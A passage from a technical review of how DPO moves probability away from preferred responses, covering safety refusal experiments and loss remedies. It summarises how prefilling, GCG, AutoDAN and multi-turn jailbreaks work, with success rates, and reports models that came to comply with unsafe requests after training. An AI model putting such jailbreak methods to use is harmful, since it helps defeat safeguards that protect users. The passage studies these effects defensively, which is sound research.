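Behaviour outside the preference data also includes answers to prompts outside the dataset. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, examined how each half of the DPO update affects such answers. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and recorded the final model's answers to held-out prompts. They then measured, at earlier points in training, whether the upward push on preferred responses and the downward push on rejected ones would each make those final answers more or less likely. Their score is the inner product between the gradient of the loss on the final answers and the gradient of each half of the objective. A positive score means that a small step on that half moves the model towards its final answers.

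For held-out prompts from UltraFeedback, most of the movement towards the endpoints came from the upward push, and the downward push had no clear tendency towards them. For prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the upward push at first led towards the endpoints and the downward push led away from them, but later in training this reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar transition.

This complicates Ren and Sutherland's squeezing account, which describes a single downward step. Wang and colleagues argue that such a local effect need not persist when upward pushes accompany it throughout training. Their results suggest that rejected responses affect the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, mostly late in training. The results don't show whether this influence is good, because an endpoint is only what the model ends up writing, but Wang and colleagues suggest that it may help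 DPO generalise better than SFT.

### Does a more likely preferred response mean better answers?

If it did, one could judge a training run by the log-probability of its preferred responses. Cho and colleagues provide a rough test by comparing DPO with three methods that made preferred responses more likely in their small Qwen run. They then trained on the full dataset and measured how well the models followed instructions:

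| Method | Preferred responses in the small run | Score, 0.5B model | Score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Less likely | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO-Positive | Somewhat more likely | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| DPO with an added SFT loss | Much more likely | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| Bounded-DPO, the paper's own method | Somewhat more likely | 27.15 | 74.28 |

The probability of preferred responses is only weakly related to performance on tasks the preference data didn't cover. The three alternatives beat DPO in five of six comparisons, but the method that raised that probability most never scored highest. On school maths problems, it scored 26.91, slightly below DPO's 27.45. DPO improved on the 0.5B model's score of 23.03 after SFT alone. The scores come from single runs and the differences are small, and the probabilities come from a separate, much longer training run on less data.

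The experiments with weak pairs provide a clearer counterexample. SFT is designed to make the responses it imitates more likely, yet SFT on weak preferred responses lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by almost eight points. Raising the probability of a response improves the model only if the response is better than what the model would otherwise write.

The opposite happened with two of the 21 Qwen datasets, whose preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Only these two made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse, and Geng and colleagues observed that both preferred and rejected responses became less likely during training on them. They suggest that displacement is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. Testing this would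 require comparing how far the probabilities fell across all 21 datasets, including those that improved the model.

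## Can the displaced probability make a safety-trained model less safe?

Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with DPO solely to refuse unsafe requests, and both ended up refusing less often. The models already refused most such requests before training, so both responses in a typical preference pair were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of both, which made the models less likely to refuse.

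### The refusal experiment

The two models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already given them some safety training. Razin and colleagues took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models decline unsafe requests, and used 85% for training and the rest (about 65) for testing.

Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If the labels differed, the refusal became the preferred response. If they were the same, a reward model called PairRM chose between the two answers. Each model then made one pass over its own pairs with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. On the training prompts, the results were:

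| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Refusal rate after DPO | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Average change in the log-probability of preferred responses | −59.2 | −48.1 |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts, and training with IPO instead of DPO had the same effect. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were short refusals that ended with the same offer to help with something else, but after DPO it wrote the email.

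### Why two refusals can teach compliance

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The label on such a pair only favours one wording over another, so a model can lower its loss without learning anything about when to refuse. Two refusals of the same request also tend to have similar hidden embeddings, so lowering the rejected one's probability lowers the preferred one's too. The lost probability can then go to responses with the opposite meaning, which for an unsafe request means compliance. A similar shift occurred when OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never" and the probability of "Yes" rose.

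This explanation is incomplete for the first words of an answer. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, cite earlier work showing that a model's first token largely determines whether it refuses. But two refusals often begin with the same words, such as "I cannot provide" in one of Gemma's pairs. The upward and downward pushes on these shared words cancel exactly, as in Yuan and colleagues' analysis of shared text. The opening can therefore lose probability only when updates at later positions or on other prompts change parameters it also depends on. The theory allows this but doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

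The pairs of two non-refusals are harder to explain. Razin and colleagues trained both models on only these pairs, and separately on only the pairs of two refusals. Refusal rates dropped with either subset, as they had with the full dataset. If similar pairs always moved probability to the opposite kind of answer, training on two non-refusals should have increased refusals.

One possible reason is that the reward model scored the more helpful of two harmful answers higher, which trained the models to comply. However, breaking ties at random gave similar results on the full dataset. Another is that refusal behaviour is fragile. Razin and colleagues cite several studies in which supervised fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data made models comply with unsafe requests. Part of the drop may therefore occur because training disturbs the model in general, regardless of which responses gained the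 displaced probability.

### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the drop:

- They added an SFT term on the preferred responses to the loss.
- They replaced the models' own answers with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which a human-labelled refusal was preferred to a human-labelled non-refusal. Various other models had written these answers.
- They kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which are the pairs whose responses the model represents least similarly.

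| Training | Log-probability change, Gemma | Log-probability change, Llama | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not drop |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not drop |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, and more than with the SFT term |

After filtering, the preferred refusals still lost a lot of probability, but the models refused more often. The probability presumably moved to other refusals, which would make this displacement harmless. A fall in the log-probability of preferred responses is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model has become less safe.

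The filter seems to work because pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tend to have low CHES scores. These mixed pairs were rare, at most about 9% of Llama's pairs if 74.4% of its answers were refusals and over 70% of its pairs contained two refusals. This is an estimate because the two figures come from different sampling temperatures. A developer with a judge model could select the mixed pairs directly by their labels. Comparing that method with the filter would show how much the CHES score adds.

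The same arithmetic may explain why the SFT term helped less. Between 21% and 26% of Llama's pairs would have contained two non-refusals. On these pairs, the SFT term trains the model to imitate a compliant answer to an unsafe request.

Filtering the 370 pairs down to 5% leaves about 18, which fit into a single batch of 32, so one pass makes one update instead of about twelve. So little training could explain why refusals didn't drop, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. A random subset of the same size would have been a useful control.

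Filtering by CHES score may also discard useful pairs in general training. When *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied it to UltraFeedback, keeping half of the pairs gave scores of 6.16 and 11.93 on two measures of alignment, while keeping 90% gave 8.13 and 13.91. Aggressive filtering is easier to justify for refusal training, where a pair that doesn't contrast refusal with compliance teaches the model little of what the developer wants.

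### How far does the result generalise?

The experiment used two small open models from 2024, one benchmark and a few hundred prompts, all unsafe. Ordinary preference training mixes safety pairs with many more pairs about other tasks. Razin and colleagues also chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, which was 50 times the rate in their UltraFeedback tests. A lower rate might have done less damage. They don't claim the effect is universal, and they note that developers have successfully aligned many models with DPO.

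Pairs without a safety contrast also occur outside such experiments. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined 5,168 comparisons of clinical answers. In 46.0% of them, clinicians rated the preferred answer no higher for safety than the rejected one, and in 4.0% they rated it lower. This doesn't show that the answers in these pairs had similar embeddings or that training on them would cause harm.

Direct replications are scarce. The later studies discussed here use different data or different measures, and their results are mixed.

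Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, come closest to answering this question. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on pairs in which a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer, with some prompts again from SORRY-Bench, and mixed the DPO loss with SFT on harmless instructions. They then attacked the models with prefilling, which inserts the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue; with GCG and AutoDAN, which search automatically for text that makes a model comply; and with multi-turn conversations that approach the harmful request gradually.

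| | Llama, original | Llama, DPO | Gemma, original | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling attacks that succeeded | 54.7% | 21.0% | 34.6% | 6.0% |
| GCG attacks that succeeded | 30.7% | 13.3% | 19.0% | 14.8% |
| AutoDAN attacks that succeeded | 19.8% | 13.8% | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 52.1% | 52.1% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| Refusals on XSTest, a test of excessive refusal | 40.9% | 45.6% | 42.2% | 43.8% |

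After the start of a harmful answer, the DPO-trained models gave the words of the preferred refusals lower probability than the original model did, yet they resisted most attacks better. The main difference from the earlier experiment is probably the rejected responses. Here they were harmful answers, so lowering their probability helped protect the models even when the preferred refusals also lost probability. In the earlier experiment, both responses in a pair were refusals, so training lowered the probability of safe behaviour.

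SFT on the refusals worked better than DPO against prefilling attacks, which then succeeded 7.1% of the time on Llama and 1.0% on Gemma. Zhao and colleagues explain this by the way DPO's steps shrink as the margin grows. At their setting of $\beta = 0.5$, once the gap between the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful response has widened by 10, a step is only about 1.3% of its initial size. DPO then nearly stops pushing the refusal's probability up, even if the refusal is still unlikely. SFT keeps pushing because its loss depends on the refusal's own probability.

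*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) applied DPO to models that had already learned to refuse through SFT. The training data included 10,000 pairs that favoured refusing a harmful request and 10,000 pairs with benign requests. In the version described below, the benign pairs favoured a helpful answer over a refusal.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after DPO | Benign prompts refused, before → after DPO |
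|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |

Three of the four models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO, but the drops were much smaller than those in the SORRY-Bench experiment. They could have occurred without displacement, because half of the pairs trained the models to refuse benign requests less often, and this may have generalized to harmful requests. Llama, the fourth model, refused both benign and harmful requests more often.

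A third study, *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the advice to train on clearly different responses. It trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts and tested them with jailbreaks. The safest models were trained on pairs of their own answers, with a reward model choosing the best and worst of several. The worst results came from pairs in which the model's own answer was rejected in favour of one written by GPT-4o or a larger model, or one humans had chosen in an existing dataset. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, by contrast, the models' own answers caused the failure and other models' answers prevented it.

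The two results are compatible if pairs can fail in two ways. Two random answers from a model that usually refuses will often both be refusals. Picking the best and worst of several answers probably gives a clearer difference in safety, while the style stays the same. Answers by GPT-4o also differ from the model's own in style. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that a simple classifier could easily tell such responses apart, and they suspect that the models learned superficial features of the text instead of safe behaviour. The two answers in a good safety pair would then differ in whether they are refusals but be similar in most other respects. This explanation still needs to be tested on the same models and prompts.

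### When the labels are to blame

A model can also become less safe because the preference data favour unsafe answers. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes such a case in the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model OLMo 2. The model refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it complied with them if the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

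To find the cause, Goodfire, an interpretability company, took the difference between the model's internal activations for the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair. It ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the change in the model's behaviour. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused. Retraining without 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%.

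Much of the problem therefore came from the labels, and DPO would have reproduced it even if it had worked exactly as intended. Displacement or bad pairs that the ranking missed might have contributed to the 37% of harmful responses that remained after filtering. Developers who see refusals drop should check for such pairs before they attribute the drop to displacement.

### What a developer would have to measure

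The training loss can fall without the model becoming safer. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, it fell while the models became less safe. In *More is Less*, when GPT-4o's answers were the preferred responses, the loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, but jailbreaks continued to succeed. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) trained models to refuse attacks that exploit MCP, a protocol for connecting language models to external tools. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the loss converged quickly, and extending DPO to 90 passes didn't significantly improve refusals.

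**Log-probabilities of preferred responses** are easy to record because DPO already computes them. A steep fall is a sign of displacement, but the runs on filtered pairs showed that displacement isn't always harmful.

The most direct test of whether a model has become less safe is to generate answers to prompts outside the training data and count the refusals. A precise estimate requires many prompts. With 65, as in the SORRY-Bench test set, a measured refusal rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2.4 for the 1,254 harmful prompts that Zbib and colleagues used.

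Safety evaluations also need benign prompts, because a model that refuses everything looks safe on harmful ones. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which proposes a method for selecting safety pairs, therefore also measures refusals of 250 safe prompts. Razin and colleagues report refusals only for unsafe prompts, so the rise in refusals after filtering may partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse in general.

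A judge model's labels also need checking. Zbib and colleagues audited 300 answers and found that their judge agreed with the final human labels 88.7% of the time. Humans labeled 44 answers to harmful prompts as something other than effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, and the other 19 were partial refusals, confused answers or safe redirections. A drop in the refusal rate can therefore overstate the increase in harmful answers.

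Before training, a developer can choose refusals and compliant answers that don't appear in the preference data, then track their probabilities. The displacement is probably benign if the preferred refusals become less likely while other refusals become more likely, and probably harmful if both kinds of refusals become less likely while compliant answers become more likely.

Lu and colleagues use a measure of this kind, the total probability of a preset list of refusals, to study excessive refusal during SFT. In one run, this probability reached about 10% for an ordinary question about hurricanes, although the quality of the model's answers hadn't suffered. Such a measure can reveal a change before it appears in the output. Suppose a model always picks its most likely first token, and this token determines whether it refuses. The model will refuse every time whether the probability of refusing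 is 0.95 or 0.55, but a small drop from 0.55 would make it comply every time.

The probabilities of fixed sentences can't replace sampled answers, though. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities of one fixed refusal and one fixed compliant sentence. In one model, the compliant sentence was more likely for 89.5% of harmful prompts, even though the model refused many of those prompts when it generated its own answers. The two sentences may have been poor examples of how that model writes. Changes in these probabilities during training are more informative than their absolute level.

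If these measurements show that refusals are declining along with the preferred log-probabilities, the developer still has to find the cause. The developer can retrain the model twice, once without the pairs that have the highest CHES scores and once without an equal number of random pairs. If refusals recover only in the first case, the pairs with similar responses caused the decline.

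## Which changes to the loss or the data prevent the fall, and at what cost?

Filtering the data by CHES score helped in refusal training, but most remedies change the loss instead. If a loss depends on the model only through the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair, every gradient step on it combines the same two gradients, $g^+$ and $g^-$. The loss determines only their weights. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* uses this fact to compare many losses, writing the step as

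$$\delta\,(w^+ g^+ - w^- g^-)$$

DPO always gives the two gradients equal weights. Most of the remedies reduce the weight on the rejected response relative to the preferred one.

### How far must the weights shift?

With unequal weights, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx \delta\,\bigl(w^+\|g^+\|^2 - w^-\langle g^+, g^- \rangle\bigr)$$

$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx \delta\,\bigl(w^+\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - w^-\|g^-\|^2\bigr)$$

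Write $\rho$ for the cosine between the gradients and suppose that it is positive, as it usually is in fine-tuning. The preferred response then doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise exactly when

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^+\|}{\|g^-\|} \;\le\; \frac{w^-}{w^+} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^+\|}{\|g^-\|}$$

The paper calls this range the disentanglement band, and states it for the inverse ratio. If the preferred gradient has length 1, the rejected one has length 2 and the cosine is 0.7, the ratio must lie between 0.35 and about 0.71. In units of $\delta$ and with $w^+ = 1$, the changes are:

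| Weight on the rejected gradient | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.40 | −2.60 | +2.20 |
| 0.71 | 0 | −1.46 | +1.46 |
| 0.5 | +0.30 | −0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.35 | +0.51 | 0 | +0.51 |
| 0.2 | +0.72 | +0.60 | +0.12 |

The last column shows the price. Protecting the preferred response slows the growth of the gap that the loss is supposed to widen.

A variant called DPO-Shift makes this trade directly. It multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

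$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(y^+) - f\,\hat r(y^-)\bigr)$$

The weight ratio is then $f$, so the first column of the table lists possible values of $f$. No single value suits every pair. For two gradients of equal length with a cosine of 0.7, the band runs from 0.7 to 1.43. DPO's ratio of 1 is already inside that band, and setting $f = 0.5$ would make the rejected response more likely.

Reward calibration, proposed in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, therefore adjusts the weights during training. It measures the lengths of the two gradients and sets $w^-/w^+$ to $\|g^+\|/\|g^-\|$, which is the midpoint of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, it multiplies DPO's weight on the preferred gradient by 1.41 and the weight on the rejected gradient by 0.71. The preferred log-probability then rises by 0.42 and the rejected one falls by 0.85, so the gap grows by 1.27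 instead of 2.20.

For gradients of lengths $a$ and $b$, the same calculation gives a growth rate of $\sqrt{ab}\,(a+b)(1-\rho)$, which approaches zero as the gradients become parallel. A model trained this way learns almost nothing from a pair of nearly indistinguishable responses, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap if the gradients differ in length.

Measuring full gradients at every step would take a lot of computation, so the method measures only those of the output layer, or of the last adapter layers when training updates a small set of added parameters. It also averages the measurements over time. The method increased the time for full training of a 410-million-parameter model from 50 to 59 minutes, and for adapter training of Mistral-7B from 11 to 11.4 hours.

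*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* reports that calibration raised the average score of DPO-trained Mistral-7B on six tests from 24.26 to 36.44. Most of this gain came from rescuing a failed run. Without calibration, the model scored 22.70 on ARC, a set of mostly four-choice science questions on which guessing gives about 25. Five other losses averaged about 36 without calibration, and adding it changed their averages by −0.05 to +0.39. On Qwen2.5-7B, where no run had failed, it raised DPO's average from 44.80 to 45.28. Calibration looks useful for preventing failed runs, but the evidence that it improves successful ones is weak.

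### Anchoring the preferred response

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, reduces the margin by a penalty whenever the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-) - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

While the penalty is active, the preferred gradient gets $1 + \lambda$ times the weight of the rejected one. In the running example, any $\lambda$ between 0.4 and about 1.86 keeps the step inside the band. A larger $\lambda$ makes both responses more likely until the preferred one is back at its reference probability. At that point the penalty switches off and the loss is plain DPO again. The penalty therefore discourages the preferred response from falling below its reference probability but does nothing to raise it further.

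Pang and colleagues instead add an SFT term that always pushes the preferred response up. Its full form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;-\; \alpha\, \frac{\ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

where $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens. They tested it on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For each of about 7,500 training problems, the model wrote 30 solutions. Those with the right final answer could become preferred responses, and those with a wrong one rejected responses. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. After the first round, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the results were:

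| Training | Correct answers on the GSM8K test |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% |

With the term, the preferred log-probabilities rose instead of falling. Imitation alone can't explain the result, because SFT on the same solutions reached only 65.2%. Running SFT first and then training on the contrastive objective wasn't enough either. When Pang and colleagues repeated the procedure with new solutions from each newly trained model, accuracy rose to 78.0%, then 81.1%, then 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round instead gave only 74.8%.

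The gradient weights may explain why the two parts work best together. The SFT term adds $\alpha/|y^+|$ to the weight on the preferred gradient, which is 0.01 for a solution of 100 tokens. DPO's own weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows. The ratio $w^-/w^+$ therefore starts at 0.83, which is too high for the example pair, so the probability of its preferred response falls at first. Once the margin passes 1.1, the ratio drops below 0.71 and that probability starts to recover. Beyond a margin of about 2.9, the SFT term dominates and both responses become more likely. These thresholds are only illustrative, because real gradients change during training. However, *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* found that CPO, another loss with an SFT term, can make both responses more likely.

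This remedy suits mathematics because few solutions are correct and the preferred ones here all end in the right number, so making them more likely is almost always good. In a chat dataset, the preferred response may only be the better of two mediocre answers, and the SFT term still trains the model to imitate it. Geng and colleagues found that such imitation made stronger models worse, and in refusal training it can teach the model to comply. DPO-Positive carries a milder version of this risk because it resists any drop in the preferred response's probability, even when that probability would shift to better answers.

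### Scoring each response separately

Another group of losses drops the margin and separately compares each response with the reference model. One is NCA, which is derived from the binary form of noise-contrastive estimation. Others come from density-ratio estimation, which directly fits the ratio between two distributions.

DIL-BCE, one of the density-ratio losses, shows how separate scores can help. Write $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the logarithms of the two responses' probability ratios to the reference model. The weights are

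$$w^+ = \sigma(-s^+), \qquad w^- = \sigma(s^-)$$

At the start, both weights are 0.5, so the first steps go in the same direction as DPO's and the preferred response can fall. If the rejected response's log-probability drops by 1 and the preferred response's stays the same, the weight on the rejected gradient falls to 0.27 and its ratio to the preferred weight falls to 0.54, which is inside the band from the example. After a drop of 2, the ratio is 0.24, and both responses would rise. The loss is therefore self-correcting, whereas DPO's ratio stays at 1 however far the rejected response falls.

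For long responses, a density-ratio loss weakens well before the rejected text becomes rare, because a drop of 2 in the log-probability of a 100-token response lowers each token's probability by only about 2% on average. This weakening protects the preferred response but may also leave unwanted behaviour in place.

Scoring the responses separately makes it possible to suppress one and preserve the other, but doesn't guarantee it. In the experiments of *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, DIL-BCE and DDRO both score responses this way. DIL-BCE stayed inside the band, but on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DDRO did so only after the researchers added calibration. On Mistral-7B, DDRO without calibration solved none of the GSM8K problems.

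Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs, because it trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. In the same paper's simplified form, its weight on a desirable response is proportional to $\sigma(s^+)\,\sigma(-s^+)$. This weight is largest when the response is as likely as under the reference model, and it shrinks as the response becomes more or less likely than that. At $s^+ = -5$, it is less than 3% of its maximum, whereas DIL-BCE's weight is close to its own maximum. KTO therefore does little to restore a desirable response that has already lost much of its probability.

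Unlike the other losses, anchored preference optimisation (APO) takes into account whether the preferred response is better than what the model would write anyway. One version is for preferred responses that are better, and it raises their probability while lowering that of the rejected ones. The other is for preferred responses that are worse, and it is designed to lower both. Someone has to choose between the versions, but a dataset can contain both kinds of pairs.

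Outside mathematics and coding, the benchmark results for NCA are mixed. Chen, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MT-Bench, which grades multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10. NCA scored 7.52 and DPO 7.34. In a direct comparison, judges preferred NCA's answers 59.4% of the time. But NCA used four rated responses per prompt, while DPO used only two. InfoNCA, which used the same four responses but shares DPO's tendency to lower the probability of preferred responses, scored 7.63. On this test, the extra data seem to have helped more than protecting the preferred response did.

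Guo and colleagues provide a comparison with the same starting model and equivalent data. They trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with several values of $\beta$ and report each method's best results:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | MT-Bench | ARC | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.69 | 4.87 | 51.54 | 2.40 | 42.23 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 61.77 | 19.22 | 43.45 |
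| KTO | 17.39 | 5.98 | 55.38 | 25.69 | 41.00 |
| NCA | 17.21 | 6.03 | 58.62 | 26.43 | 42.35 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.21 | 6.06 | 61.26 | 29.02 | 43.81 |
| PRO, single labels | 20.46 | 6.06 | 59.81 | 30.13 | 42.72 |

KTO and NCA beat DPO on MT-Bench and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, but did worse than DPO on the other three benchmarks. Choosing the best of several settings by their test results inflates every method's score, especially for methods that are sensitive to $\beta$.

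KTO also failed to stop answers from growing longer, a common side effect. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B with KTO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness judgements at $\beta = 0.1$, the model's average answer length grew from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell by 6.64 points. With PRO, both stayed close to their first measured values.

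### Restoring the missing regulariser

PRO approximates the regulariser that DPO applies only to labelled pairs. Its device is the "hyper response" $\mathcal{H}$, which stands for all unseen responses to a prompt together. Its probability needs no sampling, because it is whatever the labelled responses leave over:

$$\pi_\theta(\mathcal{H} \mid x) = 1 - \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

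The version for pairs then treats each labelled response as tied with the hyper response. For a single pair, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)\bigr) \;-\; \frac{1-\eta}{\eta} \sum_{y \in \{y^+, y^-\}} \Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(y) - \hat r(\mathcal{H})\bigr) + \log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(\mathcal{H}) - \hat r(y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of weight on labelled responses. The first part is DPO. Each term in the sum is lowest when the labelled response and the hyper response have the same implicit reward, so a joint fall of both labelled responses now raises the loss.

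Responses of ordinary length have such small probabilities that the hyper response has nearly all the probability before and after training, so its implicit reward is practically zero. The extra terms then just pull each labelled response towards its reference probability. At $\eta = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when the preferred response has an implicit reward of 0.53 and the rejected one −0.53. At $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred log-probability therefore rises by 5.3 and the rejected one falls by the same amount. The margin stops at about 1.06 instead of growing without limit. With $\eta = 0.9$, the two implicit rewards are 1.33 and −1.33.

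The hyper response fixes the total probability of all unseen responses but not how that probability is divided among them. Guo and colleagues consider this a much smaller problem than DPO's, since most unseen responses start out extremely unlikely. For an unsafe request, though, the hyper response contains both the other refusals and the compliant answers, and the loss is the same whichever of them gains probability.

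PRO also needs careful tuning when the data are imbalanced. Guo and colleagues removed 99% of the desirable responses from the Anthropic dataset and trained Pythia-6.9B on single labels. With the settings that had worked on the full data, the model repeated meaningless tokens and won only 5.57% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. Raising $\beta$ tenfold and a hundredfold didn't solve the problem, but raising the weight of the regulariser did. The win rate was 35.24% at a weight of 10, 57.21% at 17.5 and 52.02% at 25, compared with 53.37% when the model was trained on all the data.

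SquaredPO replaces the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the reference model, one whose penalty for a single response is lowest when its probability hasn't changed. Write $t^+$ and $t^-$ for the ratios of the trained model's to the reference model's probabilities. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\ln t^+}{t^+} - \beta\,\frac{\ln t^-}{t^-}\right)$$

Without the divisions by $t^+$ and $t^-$, this would be DPO. Pipano and colleagues describe it as DPO with an adaptive $\beta$, which grows when a response becomes less likely and so should resist a further fall.

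The gradient weights suggest a different explanation. As long as both ratios are below $e$ (about 2.7), the response that has fallen further gets the larger weight. In a pair with a positive margin, that is the rejected response, so a single step puts even more downward pressure on the preferred response than a DPO step would. SquaredPO limits the damage by reaching a given margin with much smaller changes in log-probability. At $\beta = 0.01$, which Pipano and colleagues used, DPO must widen the gap between the log-probabilities by 400 to reach a margin of 4. SquaredPO reaches the same margin if the rejected log-probability falls by about 4.5 and the preferred one does not change. Raising the preferred response's probability adds little to the margin, because $\ln t / t$ peaks at $t = e$ and then declines.

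This fits the measurements from their summarisation runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO and without the most extreme falls. Of those that fell in the first pass over the data, only 4.21% kept falling in each of the next three, compared with almost all under DPO. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries with those of the untrained model:

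| Passes over the data | SquaredPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the deterioration, but its summaries were hardly better than the untrained model's at any point in training. After one pass over the data, DPO's summaries were at least as good as SquaredPO's, and its scores were equal or slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 (29.6 against 29.2) and MT-Bench (7.925 against 7.924). In this experiment, stopping DPO after one pass would have improved quality as much as switching to SquaredPO did. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, so tuning might improve its results.

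### Weakening the push on rejected responses

Ren and Sutherland add SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, without changing the DPO loss. This weakens the squeezing effect by first making the rejected responses more likely. It may also make the rejected response's gradient smaller, so that it lowers the preferred response's probability less. But when *Gradient-Gated DPO* tested the method, it did not reduce the fall in the probability of preferred responses. It also trains the model to write the rejected responses, which is a poor idea if they are harmful.

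A gate in the loss has a similar effect because it shrinks the negative gradient when the rejected response is already unlikely. In the earlier example, where the favourite token had a probability of 0.80, skipping the second negative step would have barely changed the rejected token's probability and would have kept the preferred token's probability from falling further.

Sharpness-aware training could also weaken the push. It first nudges the model in the direction that increases the loss, then uses the gradient from that point. Applied to the logits, the nudge makes the rejected token more likely, so the correction is smaller. In the same example, with a nudge of length 0.5 before the first negative step, the preferred token's probability would fall from 0.15 to 0.096 instead of 0.088, so most of the fall would remain.

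### When the preferred response holds steady but skills decline

Even fully preventing the fall in the preferred response's probability doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using a DPO loss on average log-probabilities per token and an SFT term with a weight of 0.5. In about two thirds of the pairs, the preferred response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened answer without numbers and dates. In the rest, the preferred response called the right software tool and the rejected one called the wrong tool.

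The SFT term appears to have done its job. Over eight runs, the preferred responses ended with almost the same log-probability per token as at the start (+0.05), while that of the rejected responses fell by 14.2. More than 96% of the margin came from the rejected side. Three tests of 160 questions each, however, gave very different results:

| Task | Before | After | Change in the correct answer's log-probability per token |
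|---|---|---|---|
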